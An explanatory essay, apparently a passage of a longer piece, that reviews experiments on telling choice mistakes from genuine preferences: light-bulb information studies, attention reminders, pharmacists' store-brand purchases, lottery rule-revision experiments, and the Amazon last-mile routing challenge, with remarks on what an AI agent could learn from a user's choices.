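Suppose a buyer who knew the running costs and took them into account would value the CFL package at v dollars more than the incandescents. Suppose also that they currently undervalue it by b dollars. They therefore act as if the difference in value were v − b, and they buy the CFL if this exceeds the difference in price. Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information is a "pure nudge", meaning that it removes b and leaves v alone. The buyer's valuation is then v − b before the information and v after it, so the change equals the bias:

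v − (v − b) = b

A buyer who would at first pay 50 cents more for the incandescents (v − b = −0.50) buys them at equal prices. Among people with valuations close to this one, information raised the relative value they placed on the CFL by $2.11 on average. If this buyer is typical, once informed they value the CFL at $1.61 more than the incandescents. Their bias was therefore $2.11, and buying incandescents was a mistake that cost them $1.61.

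A buyer who would at first pay $5 more for the incandescents would still pay about $3.23 more after being informed, since information reduced preferences this strong by about $1.77. The method treats that remainder as taste, whether it comes from the colour of the light, the warm-up time or something the buyer couldn't name. It can therefore detect a preference based on experience even if the buyer never describes it.

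These figures are averages over many people. In the comparison group, which had learned nothing relevant, about 90% of people gave a second valuation within $2 of their first, but many did not repeat it exactly. A $2 change in one person's valuation could therefore be partly noise. An AI agent that compares one user's answers before and after informing them would need to repeat the test over several similar purchases.

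### Why a subsidy could help and a ban could not

A small subsidy for CFLs changes the choices of people who only slightly prefer incandescents. Many of them would choose the CFL without a subsidy if they were informed. A larger subsidy also changes the choices of people with stronger preferences, and a ban affects everyone. The table follows Allcott and Taubinsky's calculation, with the steps between $4 and $10 combined. Both packages cost the same to supply and taxpayers fund the subsidy, so the net gain from a switch is the bias minus the buyer's original preference for incandescents.

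| Policy that makes them switch | Share of all buyers | Original preference for incandescents | Estimated bias | Net gain per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of up to $1 | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | $1.61 |
| $1 to $2 | 5.2% | $1.50 | $2.16 | $0.66 |
| $2 to $3 | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | $0.91 |
| $3 to $4 | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$1.73 |
| $4 to $10 | 1.7% | about $6.60 | $1.77 | about −$4.90 |
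| Only a ban | 4.3% | $15 (assumed) | $1.77 | −$13.23 |

The best subsidy on this calculation is $3, which produces a gain of 26 cents per package sold. Many electric utilities were offering somewhat less, $1 to $2. A ban produces a loss of 44 cents per package. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that a moderate subsidy might make buyers better off, but that inattention and lack of information did not by themselves justify a ban. Their calculation left out pollution and other possible reasons for a ban.

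The ban produces a loss only because of the 4.3% of buyers in the last row. Without them, it would produce a gain of about 13 cents. These people chose the incandescents even when the incandescents cost $10 and the CFL was free, so the experiment shows only that their preference was worth at least $10 to them. The researchers assumed $15, the typical size of the answer when they asked such people for a hypothetical figure. Using $10 instead would still leave a loss of about 23 cents, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. It is more sensitive to the estimate of bias, since a ban would break even if the true biases were 1.69 times as large.

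### Errors that the information leaves in place

The true biases may have been larger. In a survey after the experiment, only about 30% of the treatment group put the savings from a CFL between $36 and $40, the range that includes the figures they had read. The information had raised these people's willingness to pay by 34% more than the group's average increase. If everyone's bias were 34% larger, the loss from a ban would fall from 44 cents to 22 cents.

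Information also corrects only the errors the researcher thought of. Allcott and Taubinsky discuss a possible "bias toward concentration", in which people give too little weight to a cost spread over many small payments, such as electricity. Showing people the total on a screen may not make the payments feel any larger.

The informed group's choices hint at something like this. An unusually large number of people valued the CFL at between $2 less and $4 more than the incandescents. If they fully counted a $40 saving, they must have valued everything else about the CFL at nearly $40 less than the incandescents. It would be a strange coincidence for so many people's dislike to cancel the saving almost exactly, so they more likely gave the saving little weight.

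That could be sensible, since people who expect to break or discard a bulb early won't receive the full saving. It could also be a mistake that the information didn't correct. Allcott and Taubinsky roughly calculated that, in the second case, a ban would produce a gain of $1.22 per package and the best subsidy would rise to $8. The same informed choices therefore count against a ban if the remaining preference is taste, but in favour of one if much of it is error.

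The researchers also tested whether putting too much weight on immediate costs made people less willing to pay for CFLs. People whose survey answers suggested this bias were no less willing to pay than others, after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Any other possible bias would need a separate test.

### Persuasion and attention

The calculation also fails if the information does more than correct errors. People who have just read about the savings from CFLs may guess that the researchers want them to buy one. Allcott and Taubinsky took several precautions. Half of the treatment group also read about the CFL's mercury and slow warm-up, which should have made them less likely to see the study as a sales pitch. Their willingness to pay rose by $2.14. It rose 35 cents more among people who read only favourable information, but that difference was well within the margin of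 error. When asked about the study's purpose, participants gave widely differing answers, and people who tend to adapt their behaviour to others' expectations did not respond more strongly. Another group skipped the first round of choices, in case people were reluctant to contradict their earlier answers, and its later choices were much the same.

Attention is harder to control. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) gave 590 people 80 choices between two options. One was a sum of money plus a lottery. The other was three kinds of coin and three boxes whose colours determined their values. Everything converted into cash, so Conlon knew how much each item should matter to participants.

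Some participants then saw reminders of one item's value, such as what 12 pennies are worth. They knew the computer had picked the item at random, and most already knew its value. Even so, their choices became 69% more responsive to that item and about 10% less responsive to everything else.

Attention can even reverse the apparent effect of a fact. On average, participants thought they had a 27% chance of winning the lottery, when the true chance was about 10%. The true odds made the option with the lottery less attractive than they had thought, but telling participants those odds made them 5.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. A reminder that left out the odds made them 9.1 points more likely to choose it, which suggests that learning the odds lowered demand by about 4 points while the extra attention raised it by about 9. Without the reminder for comparison, an analyst might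 conclude that people prefer worse odds.

Allcott and Taubinsky meant to redirect some of the buyer's attention, since ignoring the electricity bill is one of the errors they wanted to remove. But a buyer who is thinking about the bill may stop thinking about the quality of the light. Part of the $2.11 shift would then come from the buyer temporarily forgetting a real taste. If more than $1.61 of the shift came from this, our buyer was right to choose the incandescents in the first place. The screen about mercury and warm-up gives some evidence against this, because it drew attention to two drawbacks of CFLs and the result hardly changed, though it did not mention the quality of the light.

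Conlon proposes telling one group about one attribute and another group about a second, then comparing how strongly each group's choices respond to the attribute it was told about. In his experiment, coins and boxes were worth the same amounts, but without reminders, people's choices implied that a box was worth 53% as much as a coin. Reminders about coins lowered this to 31%, and reminders about boxes raised it to 147%. Comparing the response to boxes in the group reminded about boxes with the response to coins in the group reminded about coins gave about 110%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the true 100%.

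This works if both messages get equal attention, which researchers usually can't check outside a laboratory. Someone must also know which attributes the messages should cover, a serious limit when the user values something that neither the user nor the agent has put into words.

### What pharmacists and chefs buy

Researchers can avoid influencing what people pay attention to by observing people who already have the relevant knowledge. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) combines surveys with records of American households' shopping from 2004 to 2011. It compares purchases of national brands and store brands that match on every recorded attribute except brand and package size. In one pharmacy chain, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29, while 100 store-brand tablets with the same dose and active ingredient cost $1.99.

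National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache remedy purchases, compared with 9% in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping. After adjusting for income, other household characteristics, and where and when people shopped, pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to buy the store brand. Chefs were 12 points more likely to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than similar people who did not work with food.

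Thrift alone would not explain this, because pharmacists and physicians were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt and sugar. Employee discounts probably don't explain it either, since the pattern persisted among people who weren't currently working. Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe, the difference between health professionals and everyone else nearly disappeared.

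Bronnenberg and colleagues call the other shoppers' choices mistakes on the assumption that experts and non-experts would get the same benefit from each product. This is plausible for aspirin tablets with identical ingredients, but it fails where products differ in ways that people reasonably disagree about. The researchers give the example of cherry and orange flavours. A chef's preference for cherry doesn't show that people who buy orange are wrong. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying the national brand by only 2% on average, so for most of these products experts' choices give little reason to think that brand buyers are mistaken.

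Experts may also care more about quality than other people do. If national brands really are better, experts would buy more of them for that reason, and comparing other shoppers with experts would understate those shoppers' mistakes. A belief can also produce a benefit. If a headache fades faster because someone trusts the Bayer name, the brand is worth more to that person than to a pharmacist who knows the tablets are the same. Persuading that person to switch would save $4.30 a bottle but could leave them with worse headaches.

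An agent could reasonably question a user's choice of aspirin based on what experts buy. The light bulbs an electrician buys might help show whether the savings are real, but they would be a poor guide to which light someone else wants in their bedroom.

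## Lotteries: asking whether people would take a choice back

In the light bulb and aspirin studies, researchers looked for facts that buyers were missing. People choosing between lotteries have the odds and prizes printed in front of them, yet their choices can still contradict each other. Researchers can point out the contradiction and see whether people take a choice back. This test assumes that the choices people settle on after seeing the contradiction are a better guide to what they want than their first choices.

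### Two choices that do not fit together

Someone offered a choice between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30 will probably take the $23. If the choice is instead between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30, they become more likely to try for the $30. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) gave people many such pairs of choices. Participants chose the smaller prize 74% of the time when it was certain, and 15 percentage points less often when both prizes were unlikely.

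The second pair is the first with both chances of winning multiplied by 0.2. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person multiplies the value of each prize by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If u gives the value of a prize and winning nothing counts as zero, the person takes the $23 in the first pair when

u(23) > 0.8 × u(30)

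and prefers the chance of $23 in the second pair when

0.2 × u(23) > 0.16 × u(30).

Dividing the second line by 0.2 gives the first. The theory therefore allows a person to play safe both times or gamble both times, but not to play safe in the first pair and gamble in the second. The tendency to do that is called the common ratio effect.

It breaks a rule called independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a 20% chance of A to a 20% chance of B, as long as the outcome in the other 80% of cases is the same for both. The argument for the rule is easier to see if the second pair is split into two stages. Four times out of five, the person gets nothing. Otherwise they reach a table where they can choose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. If they would take the $23 once there, it seems odd to plan beforehand to gamble.

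But a certain $23 gives the person a security that a 20% chance of $23 doesn't, because they know they will go home with money and can't be disappointed. Expected utility theory has no term for this feeling, just as the time-saving agent's objective has no term for the park. Or the person may have treated 16% and 20% as much the same and looked only at the prizes. An AI agent that learned a user's attitude to risk from such choices would treat the user differently depending on which explanation it accepted.

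### Letting people revise the choice or the rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people decide for themselves whether they had made a mistake. Their laboratory experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

Participants first looked at six rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they could let the researchers apply it for them or make the relevant choice themselves. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. One randomly selected decision from the whole experiment determined each person's payment, so accepting a bad rule could reduce it.

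Participants also saw six meaningless rules and the opposite of every real rule, such as one that would give C to the person in the example. Between 82% and 90% accepted each real rule, while between 5% and 15% accepted each opposite.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from earlier studies because these choices tempted people to break the rules. People who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

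Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding what the rule and their choices imply. The table shows the percentage of conflicts that ended each way.

| Rule | Number of conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
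|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Dominance: pick the lottery with the better chance of reaching any given prize | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Independence: mixing the same thing into both lotteries changes nothing | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
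| Branch independence: replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| All six rules | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| All the opposite rules | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule by changing only one of the two, they changed their choices and kept the rule 79% of the time for real rules, but only 36% of the time for opposite rules. A general wish to obey whatever rule was on the screen should have affected both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

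People left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, perhaps because they were tired. The share rose from 31% at the first opportunity to 40% at the last, which is weak evidence of fatigue. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they accepted more rules and ran into more conflicts, and the share rose from 33% to 65%. Someone who leaves a conflict unresolved has not necessarily decided that the rule and the choice are both right.

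The evidence for independence, the rule that the common ratio effect breaks, is much weaker than the overall figures suggest. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this rule again online with 500 people and a simpler revision screen, and found that participants were no more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to fit its opposite. When their choices conflicted with independence, participants changed them to fit the rule in 31% of cases, dropped the rule in 24% and left the conflict in 40%. For the opposite of independence, the figures were 31%, 22% and 41%.

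The online participants also answered puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a common test of whether people stop to reflect. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do each (27% versus 30%). Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into this correlation, but it does not support the idea that more reflective people come to accept the rule.

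### Showing people the contradiction without the rule

Researchers can also show people two of their own conflicting choices without stating any rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same decision in several forms, such as a two-stage lottery and the equivalent single-stage lottery. If a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way each time. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

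About half of these screens showed answers that already agreed, which revealed how often people change an answer merely because someone asks about it. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the answers that conflicted and 1.9% of those that agreed. By the end of that session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%.

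Benjamin and colleagues split independence into six simpler rules, and students followed five of them more closely after reconsidering their choices. Under the sixth, what might have happened in other circumstances should not affect a choice, and students broke this rule as often as before. If they had been revising their answers only to look consistent, they should have revised these too, so the exception makes the other revisions more credible. It also suggests that people care how an outcome compares with what might have been, and don't want to be talked out of it.

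The students earned a flat fee, so their answers did not affect their pay, and they had volunteered for two long sessions. Still, the researchers found that the students became more consistent, with no systematic change in how much risk they were willing to take. One would expect this result if the conflicting answers were mistakes in expressing a fairly stable attitude to risk.

### Whether the rule suggests the right answer

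People may infer from a simple, sensible-looking rule what they are supposed to do. The opposite rules in the Ohio experiment controlled for a tendency to accept any rule, but not for a wish to appear sensible. They may even have made the real rules look better by comparison. Benjamin and colleagues raised the related objection that the screen contained an implicit argument for each rule and none against it.

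People seem less willing to give up choices that violate independence when they hear both sides. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) describes a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse found the same in two larger studies in 2024 and 2025.

Bayle and colleagues also reanalysed the Ohio data. The original analysis had treated every conflict as independent evidence, although one person could contribute many, and had given more weight to rules with more questions. After correcting both problems, they still found that people changed their choices more often for the real rules than for the opposites. But when they looked at each rule separately, the difference was clear only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

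They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives alone. 78% accepted the rule, but 51% accepted its opposite, which suggests that many people were agreeing without much thought. Those who accepted the rule and broke it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference held up but was far smaller than in the laboratory, where the same calculation gives 71% and 17%.

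A rule can fail this comparison even if people don't reject it. People changed their choices in 79% of the conflicts with consistency, but the rule still failed because so few people had accepted its opposite that there were only seven conflicts to compare with. For independence, Bayle and colleagues conclude that people reject the rule, but they also suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken a rule about mixtures of lotteries. An agent should respect the preference of someone who rejects independence, but someone who can't see the conflict may be making an error that nobody has yet managed to explain to them. We would expect people who reject the rule to drop it, but only 16% did so in the laboratory and 24% online. The most common response in both experiments was to keep the rule and go on breaking it, which fits either explanation.

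### Whether people would delegate to someone who follows the rules

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who break the rules would prefer to delegate their choices to someone who follows them, which is close to the situation of an AI agent. In an experiment in Bonn, they offered 237 participants a "choice assistant" for each of four rules, to make a future choice on the participant's behalf. The four rules did not include independence.

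The experiment left out the absurd opposite rules and gave people a visible reason to break the sensible ones. In one problem, participants chose between these two lotteries.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lotteries A and B each have a 20% chance of paying €30. A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and B has a 38% chance, so the dominance rule requires choosing A. But someone who picks A has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that B would have paid €30. In the earlier study this problem comes from, where the payoffs were a third as large, 42% of 90 people chose B. Someone who chooses B to avoid regret cares about how the outcome will feel, which the rule leaves out.

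People were choosier about the assistants when there were no absurd rules for comparison. About 83% accepted the assistant for dominance, 68% the one for transitivity, 54% the one for consistency and 40% the one for branch independence. In Ohio, 82% had accepted branch independence. When people chose for themselves, those who had accepted an assistant broke its rule in 41% of cases, and those who had declined it broke the rule in 39%.

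Participants then reviewed all their choices, including those that broke no rule. In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers call a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up wanting the assistant. They call it intentional if the person kept it and ended up without the assistant. About a quarter of the cases fell into one of these two groups, and roughly 70% of those were intentional. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes were as common as intentional violations.

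This way of counting makes intentional violations easier to find than mistakes. Someone who declined the assistant at the start and then changed nothing counts as having broken the rule intentionally, even if they were just bored, whereas a violation counts as a mistake only if they go back and change something. People may also decline an assistant because they like choosing for themselves, whatever they think of its rule. The 70% is therefore no better a general estimate than the 47% from Ohio. But the gap between the two experiments shows how much people's approval of a rule depends on the other rules they see and on whether anything reminds them of a reason to break it.

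### What makes a choice improvable

Bernheim, Nielsen and colleagues call a choice "improvable", a term they prefer to "mistake", if someone who had the same information, fully knew the chooser's aims and reasoned perfectly would choose differently. A shortcut that saves a tired person some effort may not be a mistake, since working out the best answer could take more effort than it is worth. But the choice is still improvable, because someone who finds the calculation easy, as an AI agent often does, could choose better on their behalf.

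A choice can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a person picks an action x from the set X of available actions. F(x) is the probability of each consequence given what the person knows, and u scores those probabilities according to what the person wants. The best choice is the action that maximizes u(F(x)).

- In a failure of characterization, the person overlooks some of the available actions or misunderstands what would follow from them, so they work with the wrong X or the wrong F.
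- In a failure of judgment, they understand the options but score them by something other than their true aims u.
- In a failure of optimization, they have the right options and the right aims but don't find or choose the best action.

The walker who thinks the road takes 19 minutes has the wrong F. Failures of judgment are much harder to establish, and Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove one. If a person drinks a lot of sugary drinks without knowing the health risks, that is a failure of characterization. If they know all the risks and still think the pleasure is worth it, no fact can show that they are wrong. Nor can a fact show that someone is wrong to avoid the road because of one unpleasant morning years ago, unless the memory makes them overestimate the chance of another.

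To learn what people value, economists often start with all of a person's choices and remove the ones that look improvable. They treat the rest as welfare-relevant, meaning evidence of what is good for the person. A test does more damage by removing good choices than by missing bad ones. If it misses some bad choices, it can still be useful because other tests may catch them, but removing good choices discards real preferences and may be used to justify overruling them.

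### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between "bags" of coloured tickets. One bag paid a guaranteed amount, and the other paid $30 with a chance of between 10% and 90%. The guaranteed amount was equally often $1 more and $1 less than the gamble's average payout, so someone who cared only about averages would choose it half the time. Other tasks multiplied both bags' chances of paying out by 0.2, as in the common ratio effect.

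As a check for misunderstanding, people wrote down the chance of drawing each colour from each bag and what that colour paid. They got 11% of these descriptions wrong. Those who described the bags correctly took the certain amount in 75% of the choices that offered one, compared with 67% for those who made errors. They also showed a larger common ratio effect (15 points against 8). On this evidence, the effect does not come from misunderstanding the lotteries.

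The researchers could check how much this test misses by using tasks without risk. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but people had to calculate it from a formula such as 0.8 × $30. One bag was always worth more, so choosing the other was an error. About a quarter of these errors came from people who had described both bags correctly. Some of them seem to have distrusted their arithmetic and taken the amount that needed no calculation. Real lotteries give people more opportunities to make such errors, so the test probably misses a larger share of errors there.

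People rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. If low confidence is a sign of error, the choices to remove are the 11% rated below 50. People played safe in only 43% of these choices, compared with 78% of the rest. The common ratio effect was also reversed in these choices, at −15 points compared with +19 in the rest. By this test, playing safe and showing the common ratio effect are sound, and the people who do neither need help.

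A follow-up experiment with 600 people shows why this conclusion is doubtful. People who reported less than full confidence rated eight possible reasons for their uncertainty. Four imply that they could have chosen better: not understanding the options, applying their own criteria wrongly, not having thought enough about their aims, and relying on a shortcut. One of these four was the top reason, or tied for it, in only 22% of the lottery choices. In half of the lottery choices, the top reason was that the chosen option was risky. People who gamble on $30 know they might lose, and they report low confidence even if they would make the same choice again.

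The explanations are imperfect, since some people who had taken a guaranteed amount also blamed its riskiness. But the answers were very different in the tasks without risk, where reasons that implied a better choice ranked first in 52% of cases. So the same confidence rating means different things in different kinds of decision.

**Matching patterns.** The third test is whether the same pattern appears where it can only be an error, as in the tasks without risk. When people made all their choices before describing any bags, they took the "safe" bag in 64% of the riskless tasks that offered a plain amount, although it was better only half the time. They also showed a "common ratio effect" of 14 points, close to the 17 points with real lotteries.

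In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea used results like these to argue that people who treat a plain sum of money as if it were a gamble can't be expressing a taste for certainty, because nothing is uncertain. If they show the same pattern when there is risk, the likely cause in both cases is that the options are hard to value. Oprea concluded that theories of risk preference designed to explain these patterns are probably of little use for judging what is good for people, and that policymakers should not rely on them for that.

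Bernheim and colleagues reply that many people mistook the riskless tasks for lotteries. The test requires the two to look alike, and someone who confuses them will apply a real taste for certainty to choices that involve no risk. If they are right, making the absence of risk more obvious should weaken the pattern in the riskless tasks and leave it unchanged in the lotteries. The table shows the results, with percentages for choices where one option was a plain amount and points for the size of the common ratio effect.

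| Version of the experiment | Real lotteries | Tasks without risk |
|---|---|---|
| People describe the bags after making all their choices | 76% safe, 17 points | 64% "safe", 14 points |
| People describe the bags before each choice | 74% safe, 15 points | 55% "safe", 6 points |
| A red box says that the task involves no risk | 77% safe, 14 points | 56% "safe", 8 points |
| Display modelled on Oprea's | 78% safe, 14 points | 60% "safe", 4 points |
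| Display modelled on Oprea's, with a reminder that there is no risk | 76% safe, 10 points | 53% "safe", 2 points |

The descriptions support the same conclusion. In 12% of the riskless tasks, people wrote down different payments for different tickets in the same bag, which means they thought it was a lottery. They chose the "safe" bag in 71% of these tasks, compared with 53% of the other riskless tasks, and the effect was 23 points instead of 4.

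Other critics had found the riskless patterns mainly among people who failed Oprea's comprehension questions. In a 2025 reply, Oprea suggested that such people are inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. He also argued that the feedback they received would have corrected any confusion. Bernheim and colleagues tested both points. If inattention produced the patterns everywhere, attentive people should show less of them with real lotteries too. But people who answered every question correctly played safe slightly more often than the rest (81% against 75%) and had a larger common ratio effect (16 points against 10), although Oprea's own data lean the other way. In the main experiment, people who failed the practice questions misread the riskless tasks even after feedback.

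This is a good reply to the claim that the common ratio effect must be an error, but it doesn't establish that the effect is a preference. The display modelled on Oprea's produced little of the effect in the riskless tasks even without a reminder, and Bernheim and colleagues can't say why. In those tasks, people still chose the smaller sum about 30% of the time, so they were clearly making errors of some kind. The check for misunderstanding suggests a preference, but it misses too much to settle the matter.

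### When no rule is broken

The choices of the walker who likes the park are consistent, so an agent that searched them for broken rules would find none. Some parts of these experiments could still help the agent, because the walker's request to save time works like a rule they have accepted but break every morning.

The agent could show the request and the route side by side, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and let the walker change the route, exempt this walk from the request or leave things as they are. A walker who exempts the walk shows that they like something about it, without having to say what. If the walker says the road can't possibly take 12 minutes, that reveals a false belief. The agent could occasionally ask about routes that don't conflict with the request, as Benjamin and colleagues did, to learn how readily this user changes an answer when prompted. It should not infer much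 from silence, especially after many such questions.

But the screen would have the same fault that critics found in the Ohio experiment. It would show the five minutes saved, which favours the road, and nothing that favours the park. Herweg and colleagues could display a reason for breaking their rules because they already suspected that people wanted to avoid regret, but an agent may have no such suspicion to work from.

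Checking for misunderstanding has a similar limit. The agent can ask how long the walker thinks each route takes. A wrong answer would be strong evidence of a misunderstanding, but a right answer would rule out only a misunderstanding about time. Bernheim and colleagues point out that people care about different features of a choice, and that some features, such as how disappointed one expects to be, are hard for anyone to report. A feeling for shade and quiet is probably hard to report too.

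Confidence ratings would be harmful if the agent took low confidence as permission to step in. One of the eight reasons people could give was uncertainty about how they would feel about the outcome, which could be common when an option's value lies in experiencing it. Asking why someone is unsure is more informative than asking how unsure they are. Bernheim and colleagues suggest acting on doubts about what the options are or what they lead to, but are sceptical that people can reliably report subtler doubts.

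Matching patterns may transfer best, even though it failed with lotteries. It requires a task in which the person could make the same error but the possible liking plays no part. Suppose the walker has to choose the fastest route to the office for a small robot that carries a parcel at walking pace. If they send it by the road but go through the park themselves, their own route probably reflects something about being in the park. If they send the robot through the park too, they probably think that way is faster. The test could even identify the walker who loses track of time among the trees, provided that they judge the robot's journey by how long their own seems to take.

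The confusion that undermined the riskless tasks could also arise here. Someone asked to pick a route for a robot may imagine walking it themselves and choose the one they would enjoy, and the agent could then mistake a preference for an error. Before drawing any conclusion from the choice, the agent would have to ask how long the person expects the robot to take on each route.

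## Delivery routes: drivers who leave the computed path

Delivery drivers choose routes every day, and records show where they stopped, in what order and how long they took. Researchers can compare these choices with how they turned out. This test has its own normative assumption, that the recorded outcome is the one the driver was trying to improve.

Amazon's software computes a route for each driver, but drivers often depart from it. According to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, drivers know which roads are hard to navigate in bad traffic, where they can park and which stops go well together, and existing models capture none of this. In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a contest for models that could learn this knowledge from past routes. More than 2,000 people took part, and 48 teams reached the final round.

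### The data and the score

*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon released, which its drivers had completed in 2018 in and around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Teams could learn from 6,112 routes, and the organizers used the other 3,072 for scoring. The average route in the first group had 148 stops and took about eight hours. For each route, the data include the stop order, travel times between stops, package sizes and any delivery windows.

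Amazon rated 2,718 of the 6,112 routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, note that Amazon did not disclose its reasons. Merchán and colleagues later explained that the ratings drew on delivery defects and on measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, but they gave no formula. "Driver experience" could mean the driver's time in the job or what the route was like to drive. If it means what the route was like to drive, the ratings may reflect something like the walker's liking for the park, but nobody could separate that preference from the rest of the rating.

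The contest did not reward fast routes. It rewarded routes that resembled the driver's, using a score that Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, set out as follows:

score = SD × ERPnorm / ERPe

SD measures how much the model's stop order differs from the driver's. ERPnorm is the sum of the edits needed to turn one route into the other, weighted by travel times, and ERPe is the number of edits. A perfect copy of the driver's route scores zero. If a driver had doubled back by mistake, a model would have had to do the same to get a perfect score. The only safeguard was that every route used for scoring had a high rating.

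### Where the drivers' extra time went

Cook and colleagues took 1,107 highly rated delivery routes on which every package had reached its customer, and computed the quickest possible alternative to each. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer on average, a difference of about 23 minutes.

Much of the difference involves zones. Amazon divides each delivery area into zones and gives every stop a zone label such as P-12.3C. A route has about 20 zones, with around seven stops each. *JPT Optimization*, by Cook and colleagues, explains that these labels also appear on the packages and on the sheets that drivers pick up at the depot. Each label seems to correspond to a bag in the van. A driver who finishes one zone before starting the next can empty a bag, fold it away and find the next package easily.

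The team computed how long the routes would take if they followed the zones more and more closely.

| Route | Average travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest possible | 10,853 seconds | 0.0703 |
| Quickest that finishes each zone before starting another | 11,235 seconds | 0.0487 |
| Quickest that also takes the zones in the driver's order | 11,725 seconds | 0.0051 |
| The driver's own | 12,250 seconds | 0 |

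Finishing one zone at a time adds 382 seconds, and taking the zones in the driver's order adds another 490. The remaining 525 seconds, nearly nine minutes, come from something else, such as the order of stops within a zone. A driver's knowledge of parking or preference for a certain street would probably show up here. But this remainder accounts for only 7% of the gap in score between the quickest route and the driver's, so a team could do very well in the contest without learning anything about it.

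### The winning methods

Just Passing Through won with a score of 0.0248. The team's program starts with a rough route and repeatedly replaces three or four of its links, keeping a change only if it shortens the route without breaking more rules. The rules came from past routes, and one is to finish a zone before leaving it. For others, the program finds a past route with many of the same zones and copies the order of those zones. The team also noticed that drivers tend to visit zones with similar labels together, and added rules for groups of zones. On the 1,107 routes, copying the order of zones improved the score from 0.049 to 0.033, and the rules for groups improved it to 0.020.

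The third-place team used a much simpler method, which Arslan and Abay (2021) describe in *Data-driven Vehicle Routing in Last Mile Delivery*. The team left the travel time between two stops unchanged if both had the same zone label. They multiplied it by 10 if the labels began with the same letter and differed in only one of their four parts, and by 100 in most other cases. An ordinary program then searched for the quickest route using these altered times. A one-minute drive to a stop with a very different label counted as 100 minutes, so the program avoided such trips where it could.

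Arslan and Abay chose this approach after studying the past routes, in which 85% of consecutive stops had the same label. But their program has no learning phase, and it uses the same multipliers in Boston as in Los Angeles. It has no information about parking or any driver's habits. It scored 0.0367 on the 1,107 routes, about half the score of the quickest routes, and 0.0391 in the contest. According to Scroccaro and colleagues, the second-place team, which scored 0.0353, also adjusted the travel times between zones. A team could evidently come close to the top of a contest about drivers' knowledge by using labels that Amazon itself had assigned.

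### Learning the order of the zones

In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), Wu, Song and colleagues at Amazon Web Services present a five-step method that learns from past routes. Their score of 0.0374 would have put them between second and third place in the challenge.

1. It turns each past route with a high or medium rating into a list of zones. If the driver returned to a zone, the list keeps only the visit with the most stops. For example, a driver who visited zones A B C D E F G F G H I J K L E gets the list A to L.
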